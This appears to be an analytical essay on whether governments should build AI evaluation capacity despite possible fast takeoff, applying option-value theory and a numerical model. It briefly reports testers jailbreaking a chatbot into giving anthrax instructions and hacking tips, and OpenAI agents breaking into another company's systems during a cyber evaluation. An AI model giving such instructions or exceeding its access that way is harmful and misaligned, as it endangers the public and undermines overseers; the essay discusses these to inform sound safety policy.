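# Is AI evaluation capacity worth building if takeoff is fast? The argument from option value

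## What evaluation capacity is, and why a fast takeoff threatens its use as warning

AI evaluation is the structured testing of AI systems to measure what they can do, what they tend to do, or what their makers can prevent them from doing. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), test their models before release, as do a few outside bodies, some of which belong to governments. The results affect developers' decisions. If a model proves very good at hacking, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests or may decide not to release it to the public.

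Evaluation capacity is the standing ability to do this testing. It consists of institutions, people with the right expertise, access agreements that let outsiders reach a developer's models, and a science of measurement that establishes what a score means. Much of the case for funding it is that testing gives early warning of dangers, so that people have time to act. Whether they have enough time depends on how fast AI progresses after the warning, and some researchers think it could progress very fast.

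### What a test measures

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines capability evaluations as measurements of what a system can and cannot do. One example, described in the British newspaper Eastern Eye's report on government testing, is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which evaluators place a model in a simulated computer system and see whether it can find the weaknesses there. Even a test this simple involves many choices. Carro and colleagues list the task, the exact version of the model, its tools and computing budget, the wording of the prompts, the scoring rule, the baseline for comparison and the statistics that separate a real difference from luck. The score may rise if evaluators allow more attempts or supply better tools. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a test that does too little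 of it understates what the model can do.

A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. To measure sycophancy, for example, an evaluator can ask a model a factual question, insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that formal measurement has mostly dealt with capabilities, and that propensities need different mathematics. A model can be too cautious or not cautious enough, whereas more skill at arithmetic never makes it worse at sums. An overcautious model refuses harmless requests, and a reckless one deletes files it should have left alone. Their framework therefore assigns a high probability of success when a propensity lies inside an "ideal band", and lower probabilities on either side. They tested it on six families of language models, shifting the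 models' propensities in both directions, and found that it predicted behaviour better than capability scores alone did.

Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from doing what it otherwise could. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, reports that four government experts in London asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot declined. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

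These terms are not standard across the field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), for example, classifies attempts to break a model's guardrails as capability testing. Distinguishing safeguards from propensities and capabilities is still useful because the remedies differ. A developer can patch a weak filter in days and retest it, but a bad propensity may require retraining, and the only remedy for a dangerous capability may be to restrict who can use the model.

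All such tests can show that a danger is present much more easily than they can show that it is absent, which seriously limits their use as warning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

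### Who does the testing, and with what

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide work in AI evaluation, according to Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Five organisations or groups of organisations matter most for what follows.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. The government set it up in 2023, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI is not a regulator and cannot approve or ban a model.

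Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the older name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026. AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. That may be slightly overstated, since NIST lists an August 2026 item on a Chinese model and, under the new name, a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation.

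METR is an American nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, although it uses their models for free.

Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which *About Apollo* defines as an advanced AI system covertly pursuing objectives its makers did not intend. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in 2026.

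The developers' own teams also test models and publish the results in "system cards", the reports that accompany a new model. NPR found that these reports often give little detail on how the teams reached their results.

An institution can do very little without the other parts of the capacity. Expertise is scarce and comes from several fields; The New York Times found former intelligence officers, academics and technology workers at AISI. Developers grant access by agreement and can limit it. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for a time with some of an employee's access. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in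 September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture.

Measurement science may be the part of evaluation capacity that is furthest behind. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the final booking is correct, so an agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass unless somebody examines every step it took. Government institutes now pool their methods through an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A May 2026 agreement between Britain and Australia also opens the way to staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

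### Three speeds, and one test

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better AI systems, which can help build even better ones, and progress may speed up a lot. A slow takeoff leaves people years to act, a fast one leaves months, and a very fast one leaves weeks or less. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern when takeoff begins, so a takeoff could begin late and still be fast.

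Suppose that a model shows the first sign of a dangerous ability on day 0, and that an outside evaluator starts a test the same day. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, or four weeks. If we assume, fairly optimistically, that interpreting the results takes another week and that deciding on a response and carrying it out takes two more, effective action comes on day 49. The decision lag, meaning the time from the first sign to effective action, is then 49 days.

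| Time the takeoff leaves | Share gone by day 49 | Position on day 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years (730 days) | 7% | 681 days remain, enough to repair the system and test it again many times |
| Six months (182 days) | 27% | 133 days remain, enough for two more full rounds |
| Three weeks (21 days) | All of it | The time ran out on day 21, a week before the test itself ended |

With two years available, the test gives timely warning. Six months is already uncomfortably short, because by day 49 the developer may have a much stronger model than the one the result describes. With three weeks, the warning arrives after the event. The example also assumes that a competent evaluator with access exists on day 0. Building one from nothing would take far longer than 49 days.

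Evaluators can work faster than this if they test less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. By its own account in NPR, it received four, or six calendar days. It had to reduce the scope of its assessment to finish in that time. If interpretation then took two days and action three, the whole sequence would take 11 days, which would fit into a three-week takeoff but not a one-week takeoff.

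Some findings come much sooner. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips past the safeguards of a new ChatGPT model, according to The New York Times. Testers can find a glaring danger on the first day, and they spend most of the four weeks looking for dangers that are harder to see. So a very fast takeoff would still leave time to warn about the obvious dangers, but it would remove most of the time for finding the others.

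How much warning evaluators can give depends on when they start testing as much as on how fast AI develops. An evaluator who sees only the finished model starts late. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a cyber evaluation. Apollo Research argued that September that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators as the remedy. Evaluators can also gain time by testing for the simpler abilities a model would need before it could do anything catastrophic. This works if models gain the simpler abilities well before the dangerous ones, but a very fast takeoff may shorten that interval.

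AI might also shorten the tests by doing some of the evaluators' work. But Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note its publisher calls rough, argues that institutions are likely to have less advance notice of problems in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, and less AI labour they can control to help understand and solve them. The note adds that the most workable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and that these methods also work less well when capabilities jump.

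### How fast people expect it to go

Informed people disagree about how fast takeoff would be, largely because they disagree about what would drive it. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, which run at different speeds: AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps to produce more chips. Anyone who thinks better software alone can produce large gains has reason to expect a takeoff of months or weeks, while anyone who thinks progress will have to wait for new chip factories has reason to expect years. Takeoff speed also depends on how hard each further gain in intelligence is to achieve. If the gains are difficult and expensive, human-level research ability comes later and the takeoff after it is slower.

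Forethought therefore links the speed of takeoff to when AI research becomes fully automated. If that happens by the end of 2027, Forethought expects rapid gains, mostly from software. It expects a slower takeoff if full automation comes by 2035, and probably an even slower one if it comes by 2045. The note does not address how likely each date is.

Other statements from 2026 are even less definite. METR says it is hard to predict when or how people might lose control of AI, and that events "could unfold too quickly for people to respond once danger is obvious". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says work on better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical "on the timescale of several months", which is a claim about urgency rather than a forecast. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators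 often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects the shortage of time to get worse. These statements don't show that a takeoff will take weeks, but they also give little reason to count on it taking years.

Because takeoff could be fast, METR concludes that the world needs evidence-backed warnings early, before the danger is obvious. A sceptic can agree that takeoff could be fast but conclude that the warnings will come too late to be useful, and that the money and people should go elsewhere. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if warning is the only benefit of evaluation capacity. Evaluation capacity may also have option value, which is the value of being able to act later if new information calls for it.

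## The argument from option value, premise by premise

An option is a right to do something later, without any duty to do it. Suppose a farmer pays her neighbour £1,000 today for the right to buy his field for £100,000 at any time in the next two years. The £1,000 is the option's price and is non-refundable. She exercises the option if she buys the field, and it expires after two years if she doesn't. If a new road raises the field's value to £150,000, she buys it and ends up £49,000 better off. If the value drops to £60,000, she doesn't buy it and loses only the £1,000. Since she can't lose more than that, the option is worth more to her when the field's future value is more uncertain.

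Evaluation capacity has roughly the same parts. The price is what it costs to hire testers, negotiate access and develop good measurements. It is more like rent than a single payment, since people leave and tests go out of date. Governments and developers exercise the option when they use a test result to change a decision, for example by delaying a release. Paying for testing does not oblige a government to restrict anything. The option expires once a takeoff has gone so far that no test result could change what happens next. Nobody knows when that will be, and the option's holders might realise it has happened only afterwards.

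### Why the theory usually favours waiting

Two papers from 1974 shaped much of the current economics of such options. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should irreversibly develop a natural area. They showed that when people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, the choice to preserve has an easily overlooked value, which developing now destroys. A planner should therefore sometimes wait even if development looks worthwhile on average. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect.

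Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their simplest example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds at once can expect a profit of $600. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, can expect $773 in today's money. Building at once gives up $173 because the firm can't get its money back if the price falls.

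In all these cases the investment uses up a choice, but investing in evaluation capacity creates one. A government that waits for visible danger before hiring its first tester hasn't kept its options open, because it never had the option of testing. It is like the farmer before she pays her £1,000. Similarly, a pilot plant may lose money and still be worth building, because it lets a firm expand quickly if the market grows.

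The usual advice to wait still applies to steps that are hard to reverse, such as a detailed law that a legislature may not revisit for a decade. It also applies to some kinds of testing, because a laboratory that buys expensive equipment to test for one kind of danger may find that another kind arrives first. So the theory supports investing early in general skills and institutions more strongly than investing early in any particular test.

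### Telling option value apart from similar ideas

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for a team of 20 people who can test whether AI models would help someone make a dangerous virus. It could have several reasons to fund the team.

One reason to build evaluation capacity is the value of information, which is how much a test's findings improve a decision. If ministers would allow the model's release whatever the team found, the findings would have no such value. Option value also requires the choice to stay open until the information arrives. If the developer has already published the model for anyone to download, even an excellent test can no longer prevent the release.

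Unlike insurance, an AI testing team helps only if somebody acts on its work. A fund to compensate the victims of an outbreak pays out after the harm has happened and does nothing to make the outbreak less likely.

Precaution means restricting something before anyone has proved it dangerous. Here, the government could forbid models from answering detailed virology questions until their developers showed that the answers were safe. This would protect people immediately if the danger were real, but hold back legitimate research if the danger were not. Paying for the testing team avoids that loss, but leaves people exposed while the team gathers evidence.

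A low-regret policy is one that looks worthwhile in nearly every plausible future. The team would qualify if its biologists' public health work justified their salaries even if AI never became dangerous. *gpt2 five years on* reproduces a passage in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, looks back on the release of the early language model GPT-2 and recommends such policies. He thinks it is far better to advocate a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" than to bet on ideas designed for one future.

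An option needn't be low-regret. Most options expire unused, and the farmer may well regret her £1,000. So anyone who defends evaluation capacity as an option has to accept that the money may buy nothing. To defend it as low-regret, they would have to show that it is useful in ordinary times. People often make both claims, but evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

### The argument in six premises

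The argument for building evaluation capacity despite the possibility of a fast takeoff runs as follows.

1. Nobody can confidently predict how fast a takeoff would be, or which dangers it would bring.
2. Evaluation capacity takes a long time to build, probably longer than a fast takeoff would leave.
3. It has uses even when it fails to give timely warning.
4. Enough of what people build now will still work when they need it.
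5. Somebody will be able and willing to use it to change a decision.
6. Its costs and harms are smaller than its value.

The conclusion is that evaluation capacity is worth building now.

Uncertainty about takeoff speed is the easiest premise to accept, since informed people disagree so widely. It matters because someone certain that takeoff would last weeks could ignore the benefits of slow, careful testing, and someone certain that it was 20 years away could postpone most of the spending. Uncertainty about the dangers also matters, because a government that knew the threat would be biological could put the money straight into vaccines and air filters.

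The investment has to come early because building a testing body may take longer than the time between recognising the need for one and the end of the takeoff. If building takes two years and the world gets one year's notice, a government that waits for the notice will be too late. But long build times can also count against the conclusion. If a fast takeoff begins next year, a two-year programme that starts today will also be too late, and the money would do more good at institutions that already exist.

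The reply to the sceptic depends on the premise that evaluation capacity is useful even without warning. It might be used, for example, to investigate an accident or check whether a repair worked. If the premise is false, capacity has value only in slower takeoffs, and the argument reduces to the ordinary case for early warning, weighted by the chance that takeoff is slow enough. That might still be a good case, but it gives someone who expects a takeoff of weeks very little reason to care.

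Tests go out of date, unlike the farmer's option, which stays the same until it expires. Evaluators who wrote excellent tests for chatbots in 2023 had to write new ones for agents. The argument can still hold if the premise that capacity lasts is partly false, because having to replace some of that capacity makes the option more expensive but doesn't destroy it. A team that must rewrite its tests every year costs more than one that doesn't, but it keeps its knowledge of how to write them.

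The argument has less room for error on the premise that somebody can use the capacity, because if nobody ever acts on test results, the investment produces only reports. The comparison with a financial option is also weakest here. A contract obliges the neighbour to sell the field if the farmer asks, but a developer that has invited evaluators in may owe them nothing, and evaluators such as AISI have no power to stop a release. One body therefore pays for the option while another decides whether to exercise it, and may have reasons not to.

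Finally, the value has to exceed the costs and harms. Uncertainty raises the value of the farmer's option because she can lose at most £1,000. Evaluation capacity has no such limit if it can do damage, for instance by making people trust an unsafe system. Greater uncertainty then makes the worst outcomes worse as well as the best ones better, so it is no longer guaranteed to raise the option's value.

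More generally, keeping options open may be unwise because a commitment sometimes works by removing a choice. If a developer knows in advance that it can't sell a model that fails a certain test, it has a reason to make the model pass, but if it knows only that the government will decide later, it has a reason to lobby. Evaluation capacity can support either arrangement, since a commitment that depends on a test needs a competent tester. But some of its value then comes from helping people bind themselves, which is nearly the opposite of option value.

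### "Radical Optionality"

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, give the fullest statement of the build-early argument. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold had already presented the idea in a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Reeves, Moldoveanu and Job (2023) had used the same phrase, also as their title, to describe a business strategy that values flexibility over a close fit with present conditions.

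Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that we are profoundly uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should handle them. The third is that a technology this powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that building the institutions to govern it will take years, so society can't wait until the technology exists to start.

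These assumptions cover uncertainty and build time well, but the other premises less fully. The assumption that governments will inevitably oversee AI is a reason to expect somebody to exercise the option eventually, but not necessarily in time. Winter and Bullock mention that AI systems may soon speed up AI research, but they don't work out how their strategy would fare in a takeoff of weeks. They do recognise that most of their policies would be redundant if progress stalls, and that preparation may no longer be enough if dire risks appear.

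Winter and Bullock present the strategy as an alternative to two others. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which government mostly enforces existing laws. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would leave nuclear weapons to the market, and that transformative AI may matter as much militarily. Supporters of precaution want strict rules soon. Winter and Bullock answer that governments are very bad at predicting technology, citing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. In a conversation with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, they also argue that Europe's precautionary approach risks producing rules without the expertise to enforce them (summarised in Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*).

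Their recommendations amount to a list of low-regret policies, each with a later use in view.

| What Winter and Bullock recommend | What it would make possible later | Costs they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that make developers publish or report information | Officials would understand the models before they wrote stricter laws | Publication could expose trade secrets |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees could report a danger even where nobody had broken a law | Some frivolous lawsuits, and a risk that staff take secrets with them |
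| Flexible rules and definitions | Agencies could update a rule without a new act of Congress | Agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are |
| Government and independent evaluations | Agencies would have test results, and staff with practice in producing them | They can imagine good testing contributing to harm, but think it unlikely |
| Better security at developers | A developer could still delay a release, because nobody had stolen the model | Little burden, since the standards would be voluntary |
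| Hiring more experts | Governments could respond at once in an emergency | Better pay for public employees |

They add secure channels for sharing information between agencies and allied governments, and they oppose any broad federal ban on state AI laws before a federal framework exists. Some of the burdens are tiny. Under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months.

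Other people who want to prepare without committing themselves produce different lists, so the argument from option value evidently doesn't determine which preparations a government should make. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs as policies that "preserve optionality". Chip controls cost some companies a good deal of money, so it is debatable whether they belong in the same category as one email every few months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), proposing an "off switch", a worldwide ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities. MIRI's *Summary* argues that work should begin before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary, because the infrastructure "could take years" to build. Winter and Bullock use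 the same reasoning about build time, though they consider a treaty banning frontier development a bad policy.

*Radical Optionality* devotes only two paragraphs to evaluations. Winter and Bullock value them for the information they produce and the practice they give the agencies that run them. They want governments to test models directly and to subsidise independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. In the United States, they would start by giving CAISI a basis in law, more money and a wider mandate. They remark that nobody seems to disagree publicly with investing more in testing, yet a Senate bill to set up a federal evaluation programme has never had a serious chance of passing. This suggests that the obstacle is political priorities rather than the argument itself.

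### Objections to giving governments more capacity

Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They concede that abuse is possible, but say that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that measures such as testing and hiring give the agencies little power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, supports all their recommendations but doubts this reply, because a determined government can often make a power more forceful than its drafters imagined. In his remarks on GPT-2 he also called policy a ratchet, since governments are reluctant to give up powers once they have them. If he is right, governments will find it somewhat harder than the farmer does to let an option lapse.

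Another objection is that flexible rules can weaken democracy, because they often let agencies act quickly by skipping public consultation. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something very undemocratic in a crisis, such as suddenly taking over AI development in secret.

They take the fear of government abuse even more seriously, so they decline to recommend broader emergency powers. Those powers would suit a fast-moving catastrophe, but officials could turn them against political enemies. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government was using emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. As one remedy, they suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they note that someone would have to develop tests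 for whether a system does so.

One reply to the claim that private bodies could do the job alone is that the best-known proposals for private governance still rely on a competent government office to license the private regulators. A group of companies may write excellent standards, but it can't force a company to follow them.

*Radical Optionality* doesn't settle the question for people who draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also stresses how unreliable technological forecasts are, but concludes that legislatures should do less and let judges adapt existing law case by case. It lists biased enforcement and regulatory capture among the hidden drawbacks of early legislation. This is a stronger objection to new statutes than to a testing laboratory, which provides information about what a model can do without changing the law. However,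 a laboratory still needs stable and independent staff. A reader who commented on Bullock (2026), a shorter restatement of *Radical Optionality* in the magazine AI Frontiers, doubted that American agencies could provide such staff after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

Winter and Bullock's replies also weaken the premise that somebody can use the capacity. They defend their measures as harmless because they confer so little power. Apart from conditional rules that would take effect when a specified event occurred, nothing on their list would let a government stop a dangerous release. An agency could learn from its tests that a model was dangerous and still only be able to ask the developer to wait. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now says that policies which preserve optionality are "not enough". He wants compulsory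 testing by qualified outsiders, and a government power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. His proposal would make the option much easier to exercise, but it would also give governments the kind of power described as dangerous in the first and third objections.

### Does the position suit industry?

A strategy that asks governments to prepare while leaving companies mostly alone is convenient for the companies. Winter and Bullock say it would impose only negligible burdens on companies, and they cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for more testing as a point in its favour. A critic might suspect that governments will never move beyond preparation, because each year's uncertainty will justify another year of it. The complaint is familiar enough that the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with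 Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can’t Predict the Future* (2026), has a chapter called "Industry convenience concerns".

In his article two months later, Bullock wrote that he expects government capacity to benefit both the companies and the public in the long term. If rapid progress causes a surge in public demand for regulation, companies might prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly. He also told supporters of stricter rules that his approach is better than the status quo, even if it doesn't go far enough for them. In the essay, he and Winter had gone further and advised such people to support these measures while they keep campaigning for more. They also write that decisions about the risks and benefits of transformative AI can't be left solely to firms that must put their shareholders first.

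This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the policies are useless. A policy can benefit both companies and everyone else, as food inspection does. The answer is less convincing about timing. Companies that welcome a testing agency while it is only learning may oppose it once its results threaten a profitable release, and Winter and Bullock don't specify what evidence would end the period of preparation. Rules that take effect automatically at a stated test result would help, because legislators would decide when to act before anyone knew which company would lose. Winter and Bullock list such rules as one promising choice among several, but the complaint is a reason to treat them as essential.

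### How much is "almost unlimited"?

Winter and Bullock's optionality is "radical" because of how much they would have governments spend on it. They think keeping options open is worth "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to a government. They argue that even if the money for a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive impact on the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". The wording may have softened since. When Clark quoted the essay in May, the passage said "an extraordinary amount" instead.

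If a measure has a 5% chance of success and its expected benefit is a thousand times its cost, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost. For CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, that means a benefit of $200 billion, which is large but not absurd if AI could be as important as the industrial revolution. For a programme costing $10 billion, the benefit would have to be $200 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Winter and Bullock probably didn't mean the thousandfold figure exactly, and a measure with a 5% chance of success breaks even when success is worth only 20 times its cost. But the calculation supports multiplying a small budget many times over much better than it supports spending without limit, because the hundredth team of testers will add less than the first.

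Winter and Bullock's example also leaves out the possibility of harm. If CAISI's $10 million has a 5% chance of producing a $200 billion benefit, the expected benefit is $10 billion. But if the work also has a 6% chance of doing $200 billion of damage, perhaps because a reassuring result leads to a disastrous release, the expected damage is $12 billion. The programme then does about $2 billion more harm than good on average, and its budget hardly affects the result. Large stakes therefore make money less important, as Winter and Bullock claim, but they also make small differences in the chance of harm far more important. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, and they limit their claim to measures that seem "likely to have net-positive results". Their argument then depends on that condition, and a 95% chance that a measure merely wastes money is no evidence that it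 meets the condition.

Opportunity cost is the other difficulty. A 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify spending on evaluation, but it would also justify spending on vaccines, computer security or AI safety research, and the calculation doesn't show which should come first. If money were the only limit, a rich government could fund them all, and $10 million would not bring the United States close to that limit. People and political attention are much scarcer. Winter and Bullock themselves observe that private employers can offer experts many times a government salary, and that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Hiring a skilled tester away from safety research sets that research back, and a bill on AI testing competes with other bills to be among the few that pass. Governments could spend far more money on evaluation than they do now and still have good reason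 to be careful about how they use experts and political capital.

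## A worked model of how the value changes with takeoff speed

A government that wants to test AI systems can start building the capacity now or wait until the danger is clear. The benefit of starting now depends on three lengths of time. The build time, B, is the time needed to create working evaluation capacity from nothing. The decision lag, D, is counted here from the start of a test. T is the time from the first clear sign of danger to the point where action no longer helps.

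A government that waits for the sign has to build first and then test, so it gets a useful warning only if T is longer than B + D. A government that has already finished building needs T to be longer than D alone. Starting early therefore matters most for warning when T is between D and B + D. If T is shorter than D, neither government is warned in time, and if T is longer than B + D, both are.

Suppose B is 24 months and D is 2 months. With 60 months available, a government can start building at the sign and still have 34 months left when it first acts on a test. With 6 months, only a government that built early gets a warning, and with half a month, no government gets one.

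Two months is a little more than the 49 days in the earlier example, and testing takes up only part of that time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), describes three levels of test. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that add some human effort take one to two weeks. The deepest tests, in which experts attack the model or volunteers try tasks with its help, can take several weeks. The institute designs and reviews its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives. That work adds to B and shortens D, which helps a government that builds early but not one that waits for the sign to start.

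### Values for each speed

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a slow takeoff (T = 60 months) has a 40% chance, a fast one (T = 6 months) 40%, and a very fast one (T = 0.5 months) 20%. A timely warning is worth 10 units, and building the capacity costs C = 2 units. Early capacity also has other uses, such as investigating accidents, which are worth u = 1 whether or not it gives a warning. It may also do harm by making people trust an unsafe system, and h is the average size of that harm. Both u and h count only what the early builder gains or suffers beyond what a late builder would.

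We assume the government that waits builds only if it has time to finish, so it spends nothing in a fast or very fast takeoff.

| Takeoff | Build now | Wait for the sign | Advantage of building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (60 months) | 9 − h | 8 | u − h = 1 − h |
| Fast (6 months) | 9 − h | 0 | 10 + u − C − h = 9 − h |
| Very fast (half a month) | −1 − h | 0 | u − C − h = −1 − h |
| Average, weighted by chance | 7 − h | 3.2 | 3.8 − h |

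The average advantage is 4 + u − 0.6C − h. The 4 is the 40% chance of a fast takeoff times the 10 units a warning is worth. The cost, C, has a coefficient of 0.6 because both governments end up paying it in the slow case.

Building now is therefore better unless h exceeds 3.8. For example, h would be 3.8 if there were a 10% chance of a mistake that loses 38 units, nearly four times the value of a timely warning.

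Almost all of the advantage comes from the fast takeoff, which contributes 3.6 of the 3.8 units before subtracting h. A slow takeoff contributes only 0.4. Tests are most useful when a government has plenty of time to act on them, but it then also has time to build the capacity to run them, so it loses little by starting late.

Evaluation capacity is worth building regardless of takeoff speed, as people sometimes claim, only if building now wins in every row of the table. The very fast row is the hardest to win and requires u to be greater than C + h. With u at 1 and C at 2, building now loses that row even if testing never misleads anybody. The other uses would have to be worth more than 2 units, and more still if testing causes any false reassurance.

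If u is smaller than that, the case for building depends on uncertainty about takeoff speed. That uncertainty can still be a good reason to build, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. But it doesn't apply to someone who is certain that takeoff will take two weeks.

### What would change the answer

The probabilities are the least defensible numbers in this model. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress. The OECD gave no odds for any of them and found the evidence too thin to rule any out. Xavier concludes that governments need arrangements that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up.

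It is more useful, then, to ask how wrong the probabilities would have to be before building now stopped being the better choice. Keep slow and fast takeoffs equally likely, and let q be the chance of a very fast one. The advantage of building now is then 5 − 6q − h. Someone who thinks testing is harmless (h = 0) should build now unless they put the chance of a takeoff lasting only weeks above 83%. That limit falls to 67% if h is 1 and to 33% if h is 3, and plenty of reasonable people might put the chance of a very fast takeoff at 33% or more.

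A longer decision lag can reverse the result even if the probabilities stay the same. If D rises from 2 months to 8, the early builder acts two months too late in a fast takeoff, and its advantage in that row falls from 9 − h to −1 − h. The average falls from 3.8 − h to −0.2 − h, so waiting is better even if h is zero. This can happen even if the testers are as good and as quick as before, since ministers or executives could take all of the extra six months to decide what to do.

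Raising the stakes changes little, because the possible harm grows with them, as it did in the CAISI example. If a timely warning is worth 1,000 units and the cost is still 2, building now is the better choice as long as h is below about 400, or 40% of the warning's value. In the original case, the limit was 38%.

### How long testing bodies took to build

The figure of 24 months for B can be checked against what happened in Britain and the United States.

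Britain's AISI was founded in November 2023, but it grew out of a task force that began work that June. When the task force's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived, the department that housed it employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Eleven weeks later, Hogarth had a small team with more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised deep access to their models.

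Testing came later. In February 2024, after almost eight months, the institute had 23 technical researchers and had started to test models before their release (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). By May it had more than 30 researchers and had published its first results, from tests of models that were already public (UK AI Safety Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). By November it had evaluated 16 models and could run several testing exercises at once. Building the tests took thousands of hours, according to Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*. Thirty full-time staff work nearly 5,000 hours a month, so finding the people may well have taken longer than writing the tests.

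The American institute that later became CAISI also started in November 2023, as ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) notes. It took nine months to reach formal access agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (29 August 2024) announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

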